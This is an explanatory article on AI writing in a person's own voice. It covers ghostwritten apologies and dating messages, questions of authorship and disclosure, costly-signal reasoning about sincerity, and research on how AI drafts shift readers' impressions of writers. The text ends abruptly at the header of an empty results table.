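# Authenticity, disclosure and trust when AI writes in a person's own voice

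## What AI writing in a person's own voice is

People now use language models, programs trained to produce writing, to compose or rework a good deal of the text they send under their own names. Examples include apologies, thank-you notes, job applications, dating messages and newspaper opinion pieces. Unlike someone talking to a chatbot that is openly presented as one, the reader takes the words as a person's and judges that person by them.

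How much the AI contributes varies widely. Suppose Maya mixes up her dates and misses her friend Tom's birthday dinner. Her apology could reach him in five ways.

1. Maya writes "Sorry I mised your dinner friday, I had the wrong day and I feel awful", and a checker corrects the spelling.
2. She writes the same sentence and asks a chatbot to make it less abrupt. It returns "I'm so sorry I missed your dinner on Friday. I had the wrong day, and I feel awful about it."
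3. She types four notes (missed dinner, wrong day, feel awful, take him out next week). The chatbot turns them into a paragraph, which she reads and sends.
4. She types "write an apology to a friend for missing his birthday dinner". The paragraph that comes back includes the line "I know how much the evening meant to you", a thought Maya had not had.
5. An AI agent, a program that can act in her accounts without supervision, finds Tom's hurt message in her inbox, composes a reply and sends it. Maya never reads it.

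Up to and including the polished version, every fact and feeling in the apology comes from Maya. When she works from notes, she supplies the substance but not the sentences. With the one-line request, she supplies only the occasion, and the agent doesn't need even that from her. In both of these last cases, the message can include claims about her state of mind that she never made.

### Terms

All five apologies are AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), defined this as communication between people in which a computational agent acts on a communicator's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. Even autocorrect counts as an agent. The definition excludes Siri and Alexa because they don't act on behalf of a communicator, but it includes a bot that a candidate uses to talk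 with thousands of voters. Hancock and colleagues also left out software that only ranks or filters what people send each other, such as a social media feed, because including it would have made the category too large to study.

They proposed several dimensions along which such systems differ, and two of them underlie the five-step scale above. Magnitude is how much the AI changes, from fixing a typo to generating an entire message. Autonomy is how far it operates without the sender's supervision. Magnitude rises through the first four apologies, and the fifth step, the agent, adds autonomy. The two don't always rise together (an automatic "happy birthday!" is tiny in magnitude but fully autonomous), so the scale is a convenience and should not be treated as a measurement.

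In 2020, the everyday example of AI writing in a person's voice was Gmail's "smart reply", which offered three short answers to choose from. Messages that an AI wrote in full were still mostly a forecast, but they are now ordinary. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) describes email agents that follow a user's instructions to read and answer mail through the mail service's programming interface. It also names Gemini in Gmail and the agent OpenClaw among the tools people already use to draft and reword sensitive business messages.

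AI assistance is any AI help with a message, from corrected spelling upwards. AI ghostwriting is AI composing most or all of a message that then goes out as the sender's own words. On the scale, it begins with the apology built from notes. Much of the research on how people react to AI writing does not clearly distinguish ghostwriting from lighter help. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) showed participants an apology from a friend, labelled as having parts that "were written with the help of AI". That label would fit Maya's polished sentence about as well as the paragraph she requested in one line.

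Some evidence suggests that the degree of help matters to writers too. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which AI suggestions for single sentences did not improve people's writing. Suggestions for whole paragraphs improved quality and productivity, but writers felt less ownership of the result and less satisfied with it. People also choose different degrees of help for different tasks. Farooq, Khan and Raza interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026). Nine accepted AI drafts or nearly finished work for lesson plans, yet eleven did not use AI to encourage or comfort a student. The sample is small, and the interviews record only what teachers said they do.

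### Who can be wronged

Tom is the most obvious person who could be harmed, because he may forgive Maya on false grounds if he reads remorse into sentences she never saw. Maya can be harmed if somebody feeds her old messages to a model and writes to Tom in her style without her permission. A third friend who writes an apology without AI can also be harmed, because Tom has learned to doubt apologies that read well. This last harm is easy to overlook because the people who suffer it have nothing to do with AI.

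### What human ghostwriters did already

People were sending words that someone else composed long before computers existed. Presidents deliver speeches drafted by speechwriters, secretaries answer letters for their employers, and greeting cards carry messages that a stranger wrote for thousands of buyers. Hancock and colleagues compare the sender and the AI to what economists call a principal and an agent, where one party gives another some authority to act in its name. The same description fits the employer and the secretary. Anyone who objects to AI writing purely because the sender did not compose the words would therefore have to object to these older practices too.

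Still, the circumstances have changed, beginning with cost. A speechwriter draws a salary and even a greeting card requires a trip to the shop, whereas ChatGPT has a free plan. AI also saves time. *Need or Reputation?* cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms in which workers with a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. With a free tool, people can get help with messages nobody would have hired a writer for, such as a text to a friend about a missed dinner.

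Availability has changed as much. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that more than one billion people use ChatGPT. In a February survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, 49% said they use AI chatbots, up from roughly a third in 2024 (The Next Web, 2026). Smaller models also run on a user's own computer, without any company's involvement.

The change in visibility seems to matter most for trust. The older helpers tended to leave traces. A greeting card's verse is printed, a secretary signs "p.p." or adds initials at the foot of the letter, and audiences generally know that presidents employ speechwriters. When a person hires a ghostwriter, the ghostwriter also knows about the help. Maya's polished apology looks like any other text message, and no one else knows she had help with it. Hancock and colleagues observed in 2020 that senders commonly do not disclose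 the AI's part, and that the recipient presumably assumes the sender wrote the message.

### How much writing is AI-assisted

Nobody has a good figure for how many personal messages people write with AI, because researchers cannot read them. The available evidence comes from surveys, chatbot logs and analyses of public text, which each measure something slightly different.

Asking people is the most direct method. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 US adult citizens in April 2026, found that 54% never use AI to help them write and 16% do so at least weekly. One in five had used it to write an email to someone, while 52% had not and would not consider it. The survey also asked those who write with AI how they use it, and the answers, of which people could pick several, line up fairly well with the five apologies:

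| Use of AI in writing | Share of those who write with AI |
|---|---|
| Rewording specific sentences or phrases | 45% |
| Writing parts of a document or message | 38% |
| Writing a whole document or message, which the person edits and sends | 22% |
| Writing a whole document or message, which the person sends without editing | 14% |

The bottom row works out at around 6% of all adults. People who send a draft without editing it may still read it first, so the share who let an agent write and send messages unseen is presumably lower. Self-reported figures may be too low, though, if people are reluctant to admit to the habit.

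Chat logs avoid that problem. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts and used a language model to sort one message from each by topic, so that no researcher saw the text. Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, but total traffic grew almost sixfold over roughly the same period, to 2.6 billion messages a day, so requests for writing rose from something like 160 million a day to more than 600 million. In about two-thirds of these requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, and in the other third they asked for new text. That suggests that polishing is more common than ghostwriting, although the two-thirds also includes translation and summaries, and the writing category includes fiction. The pattern looks similar in offices, where *AI in the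 Enterprise* (2026) found that almost a quarter of the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a workplace chatbot, is for editing text.

Neither surveys nor logs reveal what share of the text that readers actually meet has been through an AI. The most careful early attempt at this is by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, which appeared in the journal *Patterns*. Their method makes no attempt to judge single documents. As *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) explains, it compares how often words occur in a large body of text with their frequencies in writing known to be human and in writing known to be AI-modified. In simplified form, the observed text is a mixture:

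observed = (1 − α) × human + α × AI

The researchers then find the value of α, the fraction of AI-modified sentences, that makes the observed text most probable.

Liang and colleagues applied this method to text from January 2022 to September 2024. In 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, α rose from a false-positive baseline of 1.5% before ChatGPT to 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. It reached about 24% in corporate press releases on one distribution service (16% on another), nearly 14% in United Nations press releases, and just under 10% in small firms' job postings. The complaints are the most relevant here because a complaint is usually one person writing about their own trouble. Complaints from areas with fewer college graduates had somewhat higher rates than those from areas with more (19.9% against 17.4%), which may mean that AI is helping people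 who would otherwise have struggled to make their case.

On test blends whose true AI share the researchers knew, the method overestimated that share by one to three percentage points. But it misses AI text that a person has edited heavily or that imitates human writing well, so Liang and colleagues suggest reading their figures as a lower bound. The estimates also leveled off from late 2023, and the researchers could not determine whether people had stopped taking up the tools or the tools had become harder to detect.

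Later work uses detectors, which are classifiers that score individual texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied two detectors to 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimated false alarms partly from pages older than ChatGPT and misses from texts of known origin, and corrected for both. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. This growth seems at odds with the plateau in Liang and colleagues' data, though the two studies cover different kinds of text and mostly different years. The share of web pages with AI text was 27.5% among the least connected sites, a group that includes small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% among the most connected. Many web pages are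 not written in a particular person's voice, so this is only indirect evidence about writing that is.

Signed articles and posts are closer to writing in a person's own voice. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a detector called Pangram on 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 and found AI text in about 9%. Pangram's makers are among the paper's co-authors. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. The flagged opinion pieces carried the bylines of US senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates, among others. Some of these people may well have had human ghostwriters before, and a detector cannot show whether the senator or an aide used the tool.

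In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on almost a million LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026, and it classed 23% as "AI-generated". It also classed 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT that way, presumably all by mistake, so the difference of nearly 17 points is a safer estimate of the AI-generated share. False alarms at that rate do little harm to an average, but they are serious for a person who wrote a flagged post unaided. Liang and colleagues note that detectors can also mistake the prose of non-native English speakers for AI text.

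### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about Maya's apology tend to confuse three questions: whether the words are still hers, whether she must tell Tom that an AI helped, and whether Tom can still rely on the message, as he normally could on an apology, as evidence that she is sorry and took some trouble to say so.

The answers to these questions can differ. The verse in a birthday card is not the sender's own, and nobody expects the sender to disclose that, but the card is still decent evidence that the sender remembered the date. A job applicant might give an AI detailed notes, check every sentence of the cover letter it writes and disclose the help. The claims in the letter are then the applicant's and the disclosure is complete, but the employer can't use the letter to judge how the applicant writes. If Maya's agent disclosed that it had composed and sent the apology by itself,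 Tom would no longer be deceived, but he still would not know whether Maya was sorry.

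## When words written with AI still count as the sender's

Whether Maya's apology is still hers depends on what "hers" means. People who argue about AI writing use at least four meanings and often switch between them. She may have composed the words herself. She may endorse them, meaning that she has read them, agrees with them and will answer for them. They may represent her accurately, so that a reader who believes them gets a true picture of what she thinks and what she is like. Or she may have given them her attention, by spending some time thinking about Tom and what to say to him.

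A spelling checker leaves all four in place. With the one-line request, Maya doesn't compose the paragraph and gives it much less attention, but she may well endorse it, and it may be true. Typing a message by hand guarantees little beyond composition. Someone who is furious and types "no worries, all good!" has chosen every word but still misrepresented how she feels.

The sociologist Erving Goffman separated some of these roles long before language models existed. According to EMCA Wiki, a reference site for researchers who study conversation, the animator speaks the words, the author selects them, and the principal is the one whose beliefs or sentiments they express. In *Participation*, Goodwin (2004) gives the example of a head of state's press secretary, who voices words that a speechwriter chose. The head of state is the principal, as the party "socially responsible for what is said".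 The two definitions of the principal don't quite match, because people can be responsible for words that don't express their beliefs, as liars are.

### The argument that endorsement is enough

A defender of AI ghostwriting will probably want to say that Maya is the principal of her apology, and that this settles whose words they are. Spelled out, the argument looks something like this:

1. When people ask whose words a message contains, what they need to know is who stands behind it.
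2. A person comes to stand behind a text by understanding it, agreeing with it and choosing to send it as her own.
3. Who composed the text makes no difference to this. A president's speech is the president's even though a speechwriter drafted it.
4. A sender who reads an AI draft, agrees with it and sends it has done everything that standing behind a text requires.
5. So the draft counts as her words, as much as if she had typed them.

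Whether she must also tell Tom about the AI is a separate matter, which the argument leaves open.

The premise about composition is hard to deny without also condemning the use of secretaries and greeting cards. The Bullshit Machines' *lesson 14 authenticity*, part of an online course about language models, rejects this premise for some kinds of writing. It advises against using a language model for a love note or a condolence letter, and argues that "passing off the machine's words as my own" undermines the sincerity of an apology. But "passing off" describes concealment, so the objection is much weaker against a sender who hides nothing, such as one who buys a printed card.

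The opening premise seems weaker. It fits contracts and government statements, which are meant to commit someone to something. An apology commits Maya too, but Tom also reads it to learn what she thinks and feels, and he could hold her to every sentence without learning that. The claim that senders read AI drafts and agree with them is an assumption about behavior that experiments can test.

### Cases that strain the argument

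In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), the eloquent Cyrano writes love letters to Roxane in the name of Christian, who is handsome but tongue-tied. Christian does love her, so the letters he approves tell the truth about his feelings, and the endorsement view has to count them as his. Yet Roxane comes to love the mind that produced the sentences, and the letters mislead her about whose mind it is. Later, during a siege, Cyrano sends letters that Christian has never seen and so has not endorsed.

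A translated apology creates the opposite difficulty. Suppose Maya writes Tom a careful apology in Portuguese, her first language, and has an AI translate it into English, which she reads poorly. She didn't choose the English words and can't check their tone, so she doesn't strictly endorse them. Most people would still call the apology hers. The defender can account for this by saying that she endorsed the original and reasonably trusted the translation.

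People who speak through communication devices face a version of this problem every day. *I, Robot?* (2025) is a first-person account of a device whose AI model learned from the user's past messages. It cites earlier research in which some users felt uncomfortable when AI responses blurred the line between their voice and the system's.

The difficulty with condolences written with AI is that they may lack the sender's attention. In early 2023, after a mass shooting at Michigan State University, administrators at Vanderbilt University sent a condolence letter written by ChatGPT. Many people were upset, and the administration apologised. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023) questioned what there was to apologise for, given that the content was not insincere. On the endorsement view, there would be nothing wrong with the letter if the administrators had read it and meant it.

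Suppose a manager's software drafts a note to a bereaved colleague and she clicks "approve" without opening it. She is responsible for the note, as people are for contracts they sign unread, but she can't agree with sentences she has never seen. The note may still be accurate, because she may really be sorry. But no thought for the colleague went into it, and a bereaved reader may care about that more than about the wording, since the trouble someone takes is evidence of feeling.

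With an AI clone, the sender does not even know that a particular message exists. For *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users about AI that imitates a person and interacts with that person's friends. Most of the uses they discussed were hypothetical, but for six participants the researchers built working chatbots with GPT-4 from 100 of each person's messages. Three friends of each participant then chatted with the clone for five minutes, knowing it was AI. When one friend asked a clone to name the worst film it had ever watched, it answered *The Room*, a popular choice online, but the friend knew the clone's owner had never seen it. A new acquaintance would have had no reason to doubt the answer, and several interviewees said they would rely on a clone more when they did not know its owner well.

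All the owners said they would take responsibility if a clone misbehaved, although they wanted its developers to share the blame. One said, "If I consented to this then it is kind of on me." They accepted Goodwin's kind of responsibility for messages they had not read. But several friends said they would be displeased if a clone kept up the friendship, because they would still be making an effort while the owner was not. Some participants also expected to start imitating their own clones to seem consistent, so the clone would become accurate because the person had changed. The sample was small and young (nobody was over 34), and people may not behave as they predict.

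People seem to trust an AI clone of someone because they trust that person. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of AI clones of managers, workers felt more comfortable with the clone if they already trusted the manager. They also could not tell where the manager ended and the clone began.

Maya wrote the apology before it was translated, and anyone who reads both languages can compare her original with the English. Someone might defend both the translation and the clone by saying that Maya trusted a reliable process, but this defense is weaker for the clone, because its answer about a film has no original to check against.

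### What readers see when writers approve a draft

The endorsement view should be safest when a sender reads a draft in her own language, can change it and approves it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, with 2,939 writers in the UK and 11,091 readers who rated their paragraphs.

In the main experiment, 1,501 writers each gave their opinion on three political proposals from a pool of 100. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model (Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek, in versions available in mid-2025) then generated another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's full paragraph. The writers had to edit this draft until they felt it reflected their opinion,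 and choose which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

Participants edited only 23% of the drafts, and mostly in small ways. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience is unlikely to explain this, since they had already written their own paragraphs. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better. They seem to have endorsed the AI text, and under better conditions than people have when writing most emails.

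Readers then rated both versions on 29 attributes without knowing that AI had any part in them. The main comparison used the AI drafts with the writers' edits, and left out cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph, since those drafts would not normally go out. The AI versions shifted readers' impressions on all 29 attributes, including these:

| How the writer or text came across | Change with AI |
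|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 points |
| More optimistic | +9.6 points |
| Clearer | +9.5 points |
| More confident | +7.8 points |
| More extreme in political opinion | +4.5 points |
| Angrier | −3.7 points |
| More educated | odds × 5.3 |
| Higher income | odds × 4.4 |
| Native English speaker | odds × 4.1 |

The points are on a scale from 0 to 100. The odds measure how much more likely readers were to place the writer in a higher education or income bracket, or to take them for a native speaker.

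All three models shifted impressions of the writers in much the same directions, and the people who wrote least confidently changed the most. With AI, writers at the 10th percentile of apparent confidence gained 18.3 points and those at the 90th gained 2.6, so the writers looked more alike. The shifts were smaller when the model had more of the writer's own text. Across the 20 attributes, the average change on the 100-point scale was 10.5 points when the model was given only the agreement rating, and 4.8 when it was given the full paragraph and asked to rewrite it. Even Maya's polished sentence may therefore change how she comes across.

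Writers welcomed some of these changes, but they also approved drafts that made their political stance seem more extreme, which most of them said they did not want. On a scale where 50 meant ambivalence, they gave an average of 80.8 to AI making their writing clearer and 35.0 to AI making their stance seem more extreme.

One explanation is that the writers had not realised it. Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and showed some of them pop-up warnings, for example that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited or preferred the drafts. The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to be the reason. That conclusion may be premature, because a general warning about AI does not show a writer how the AI changed her own paragraph.

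They also tried to fix the problem in the model, with 769 further writers. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance reduced the shift towards extremity only from 7.4 points to 6.2, which could be chance. A method called reranking worked better. The AI generated ten candidate paragraphs from the writer's bullet points. One trained model, *f*, predicted how readers would place the stance of each candidate *y* on the 100-point scale, and a second, *g*, used the bullet points *b* to predict how they would place the writer's own paragraph. Since 50 is the neutral midpoint, the difference in extremity is:

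δ = |f(y) − 50| − |g(b) − 50|

The system chose the candidate with the smallest difference, weighting shifts towards extremity about one and a half times as heavily as shifts towards moderation. This cut the effect to 3.4 points, less than half its original size. But the reranked drafts also made writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than ordinary AI drafts did, and writers preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Readers tend to see confidence and extremity together, so it is hard to remove one and keep the other. Röttger and colleagues point out that this leaves AI developers with little incentive to make the change.

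Two last experiments, with new readers, tested whether these impressions affect what people do. In one, 802 readers received 20p for each paragraph they read and decided how much of it to give the author. They were told that the amount would be tripled and that the author could send some back. On average, they gave AI-assisted authors 1.56p more. In the other, 7,996 readers gave their views on a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their views 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than the human ones did.

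Both effects were much larger for paragraphs where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across (2.49p and 2.87 points) than where it had changed little (0.58p, and no reliable difference in persuasion). Röttger and colleagues infer that the distortion caused the effects. But AI changed impressions most where the writer's own paragraph was weakest, so the larger effects may partly reflect a bigger gap in writing quality.

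### What a defender of endorsement can reply

These results are a problem for the endorsement view. The writers could correct the drafts, and the comparison included only drafts they liked at least as much as their own work, yet readers still formed a different picture of them. Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with what the writers reported about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. The difference therefore doesn't seem to come from AI helping inarticulate people show what they were like.

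Perhaps the best reply is to narrow the claim so that Maya answers only for what her message states. If a reader concludes from smooth prose that she went to an expensive university, that is the reader's mistake, and a good human editor would cause the same one. This reply works well for education and income but badly for political extremity, because the strength of an opinion is part of what the paragraph states and so part of what the writers were supposed to be endorsing.

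The defender could also say that the writers may have accepted some extremity to get the clarity, as people sign a lease with a clause they dislike because they want the flat. The reranking result fits this explanation, since fewer writers wanted the AI draft when it was less polished but closer to their stance. If that is what happened, they did endorse the text. But readers don't know about the compromise and assume the writers hold the stronger opinion.

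A more sceptical defender might ask what counts as the unaided self, since people already choose flattering photographs and rehearse their anecdotes. An essay in Contexts, a sociology magazine, describes a journalist who sent AI clones on virtual first dates for him, and raises the question of whether authenticity in dating has ever been possible. But Röttger and colleagues compared the AI drafts with paragraphs that people had written for others to read, so the shifts they measured are in addition to any curating the writers had already done.

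The participants were paid to give opinions on assigned topics, and someone with more at stake, such as a person apologising to a friend, may read the draft more carefully. The results held when the researchers excluded topics that writers knew or cared little about, but nobody has run this experiment on apologies or love letters.

Together, the replies support a narrower claim than the original one. Maya becomes responsible for a draft by reading and approving it, but that doesn't make the draft a reliable guide to how strongly she feels or what she is like.

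### Signing a text without feeling like its author

Senders often don't feel that an AI text belongs to them, even when they put their names to it. In a study by Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, 30 people each produced four postcards from New York and uploaded them to a website. They wrote one themselves, edited an AI draft of another, picked a third from three AI drafts and received the last one ready-made from the AI. On a scale from "me" to "AI", they tended to say that the AI postcards should belong to the AI. Yet for each type of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field, and most of the others entered only their own names.

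The form's design seems to explain a good part of this. In a second study, 71 of 96 people credited the AI when they chose authors from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3". When Draxler and colleagues told the same people that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the text, 79 credited the ghostwriter. Those who thought AI needed no credit often described it as a tool, "just like we don't mark that we used Word or Google Docs". In the first study, one participant worried about causing offence by seeming like someone who "couldn't be bothered", and another said that hiding the AI's part "feels a bit like cheating".

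A defender of endorsement can accept all this, because signing a greeting card means "this is from me" and the signer need not feel like the author of the verse. But the postcards are an odd test of that idea, because they described a trip the participants had not made, and no friend received one.

How a tool works may affect how much of the text feels like the writer's own. In the first postcard study, people who felt more in control also felt more ownership, but training the model on a participant's own writing made no detectable difference. The study had only 30 participants and used GPT-3, a 2020 model, so it is weak evidence that personalisation doesn't matter. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) also found that AI help eroded writers' sense of authorship, but it recommends personalising suggestions to the writer's style, keeping them small and offering them only on request. Feelings about the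 text may matter more when the message is intimate. Givi, Kirk and Hass reported in February 2026 that using generative AI to write heartfelt messages has a negative psychological effect on the sender.

### Dating messages and the "true self"

Other senders say that AI makes them sound more like themselves. Lennart Ante interviewed 45 dating app users for *The Cyrano Effect* (2026), published in the journal *Telematics and Informatics*. Of these, 23 had used AI to help write profiles or messages, and 22 had confirmed or suspected that a match was using it. Ante recruited them from English-language dating communities, mostly in North America and Europe, according to *Love at first prompt?*, an article from Constructor University, where he works.

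Most of the AI users did not think they were cheating. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026), a summary from an institute that Ante co-founded, mentions a woman who described herself as "great in person but terrible at texting". She saw the AI as a translator for thoughts she already had. Another woman, whose first language was not English, wanted matches to judge her personality and not her phrasing. Ante calls this "prosthetic authenticity" (also reported as "assisted authenticity"), meaning that a message is authentic if it matches the inner self, even when software helped write it. Some users offered no such defence and treated early dating as a numbers game in which AI saved time.

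Prosthetic authenticity is a claim that words written with AI represent the sender accurately, and a first date tests that claim. Many users dreaded the meeting because they would have to be as witty and confident in person as they had been in the chat. One compared it to cramming for an exam about a fake version of himself. For some, the gap between chat and person was too wide and the connection ended. These accounts fit what Röttger and colleagues found with political paragraphs. Writers often thought the AI version reflected them better, but it gave readers a less accurate impression. People may be poor judges of how a text makes them look to a stranger.

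The recipients used words such as "violated" and "duped". Some began testing their matches, for instance by making a typo to see whether the other person would mirror it. The two groups were not couples, so their accounts concern different conversations, and some recipients only suspected AI. Still, the recipients' complaint was largely about who had composed the messages. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, use the term "covert triad" for a relationship that feels as if it involves two people but in practice includes a third party. One man in Ante's study had fallen for the way a woman expressed herself and then learned that the expression was scripted, a complaint that would stand even if she had meant every message.

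## Why recipients care who did the writing

When the man in Ante's interviews learned that a match's messages followed a script, he minded who had composed them. Tom, by contrast, mainly wants to know from Maya's apology whether she is sorry. An apology is sincere if the sender feels the regret it expresses. Tom can't observe Maya's regret, so he has to infer it from what she does, including how much trouble she seems to have taken over the message.

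Experiments on forgiveness suggest that people do read apologies in roughly this way. In *Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value*, Forster, Billingsley and colleagues (2021) separately varied whether someone apologised and how valuable the relationship was. Their results supported the idea that apologies lead to forgiveness by making the relationship seem more valuable. *Two is better than one* (Okada, Kimoto and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment about robots, but it also cites earlier studies in which people found apologies more sincere when making them involved a sacrifice.

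### Costly signals

Anyone can type "I'm sorry", so the words alone are weak evidence of regret. They become better evidence if sending them takes more time or effort than a person who wasn't sorry would spend. Economists call an act like this a costly signal. Michael Spence developed the theory in 1973 to explain what employers learn from a degree. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but if able people find it easier to get a degree, having one is evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

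The important thing is the difference in cost between people who have the trait and people who lack it. Suppose that Tom forgives anyone who sends him a thoughtful apology, and that his forgiveness is worth 30 minutes of work to the sender. A friend who is sorry can write the apology in 10 minutes, because she has been going over the evening in her head already. An indifferent friend needs 45 minutes to work out what a sorry person would write. Only the sorry friend will bother, so an apology is good evidence of regret as long as:

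cost if sorry < value of forgiveness < cost if indifferent

If both friends have a chatbot that produces a thoughtful apology in one minute, both will send one, and Tom can't tell them apart by whether they apologize. A weaker tool that only halves the work has the same effect at first, because the indifferent friend now needs 22.5 minutes, less than forgiveness is worth to her. But Tom could start to expect apologies that take twice as much work. The friends would then need 10 and 45 minutes again, and people would write more elaborate apologies without saving any time. Khadpe and colleagues warn of a "communicative race" like this, in which everyone has to express more warmth to make the same impression.

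If the indifferent friend can get better text from the chatbot as easily as the sorry one can, Tom gains nothing by expecting it. Maya would have to show her regret in some other way, such as taking him out to dinner next week.

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) applies the same theory to written messages in general. Readers learn about a writer from her words, tone and sentence structure, and Zhu and Molnar argue that generative AI makes these signals easier to produce and less credible.

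### Mental proofs

Costly signals are a type of "mental proof", the term Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) use in *Undermining Mental Proof* for an observable action that certifies something unobservable, such as a person's intentions, values or knowledge. People need mental proofs most when they have little other reason to trust each other. The paper argues that AI can make cooperation harder by making it easier to decide what to say.

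Effort is only one way to give such a proof. Wojtowicz and DeDeo also discuss proofs of knowledge, an idea from computer science in which someone shows that she knows something by doing what only a person who knew it could do. If Maya writes that she is especially sorry because this was Tom's first birthday since his father died, he can see that she understands why the dinner mattered. The chatbot's line "I know how much the evening meant to you" doesn't prove that, because it would suit almost any birthday. Personal details are therefore still useful evidence when the AI has no access to them, but an agent that can search Maya's inbox might find the detail about Tom's father and include it without her.

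AI also removes only some of the difficulty of apologising. In a study described by Chicago Booth, Shereen Chaudhry and Valeria Burdea looked at conflicts in which both sides had made mistakes, and their results suggest that neither person wants to apologise first. If Tom had also behaved badly that week, Maya's willingness to apologise first would still be evidence that she cares about the friendship, even if a chatbot had written every sentence.

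### Evidence of coldness or weaker evidence of warmth

Suppose Tom thinks less of Maya after finding out that she used AI for her apology. Khadpe and colleagues distinguish two explanations. He may take the AI use as evidence that she is cold and calculating, or he may not hold it against her but treat the apology as weaker evidence that she is warm. They call the second explanation signal diagnosticity, where diagnosticity is how strongly a message distinguishes warm senders from cold ones. Psychologists use "warmth" to mean whether someone means others well, which covers traits such as kindness and trustworthiness.

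Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference clearer. Imagine that Tom hardly knows Maya and starts with an even chance that she is warm. He believes that 80% of warm people and 20% of cold people would send an apology like hers. The chance that she is warm, given the apology, is:

P(warm | apology) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

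Now he learns that AI helped. He thinks warm people would be as likely as before to send such an apology, but that 50% of cold people would send one too, because it takes them so little effort:

P(warm | AI-assisted apology) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

Tom still thinks Maya is more likely to be warm than cold. He is just less sure of it.

AI can have the opposite effect on a message that blames Tom, making its sender look warmer. If warm and cold people are equally common, and 20% of warm people and 80% of cold people would send the message, the chance that the sender is warm is 20%. But perhaps AI makes it easier for warm people to send criticism they would otherwise have kept to themselves. If that raises their rate to 50%, the chance that the sender is warm rises to about 38%.

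The results are different if AI use is itself a sign of coldness. Suppose cold people are twice as likely as warm people to use AI for any message. Learning that the sender used AI then halves the odds that they are warm, whatever the message says. The odds drop from 4:1 to 2:1 for the apology, and from 1:4 to 1:8 for the blaming message.

| Chance that the sender is warm | Apology | Blaming message |
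|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 20% |
| With AI, if AI weakens the evidence | 62% | 38% |
| With AI, if AI use is a sign of coldness | 67% | 11% |

Both explanations predict that people will think less of someone who uses AI to apologise. Researchers need unfriendly messages to tell the two explanations apart, but earlier experiments mostly used friendly ones such as greetings, thanks and apologies.

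The calculation also bears on whether Maya should send an AI-assisted apology at all. If AI only weakens the apology as evidence of warmth, receiving it can't lower Tom's estimate of the chance that she is warm below his initial 50%, but silence can. In the same example, 20% of warm people and 50% of cold people would send nothing even with AI available, so silence would lower his estimate to 29%.

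### Testing thanks, apologies, brags and blames

Khadpe and colleagues ran two studies with 399 US participants in total. Each person imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John, read a short message from him, and then judged either the message or John. Some participants saw a label about AI help, and others saw the same text without it. ChatGPT had written all the messages, so the label was the only difference.

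The first study, with 119 people, used an apology and a blaming message. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be to do so. The researchers then calculated:

score = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

This is Bayes' rule with an even starting chance, using ratings in place of probabilities. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help tell warm people from cold ones. The apology's score fell from 0.75 without the label to 0.50 with it, and the blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50. On average, participants saw the AI-assisted messages as no evidence of warmth or coldness, a stronger effect than in Tom's example. Only the change for the apology was statistically significant by itself, but the label's effects on the two messages also differed significantly.

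In the second study, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7 after a message of thanks, apology, bragging or blame.

| Message | No label | AI label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
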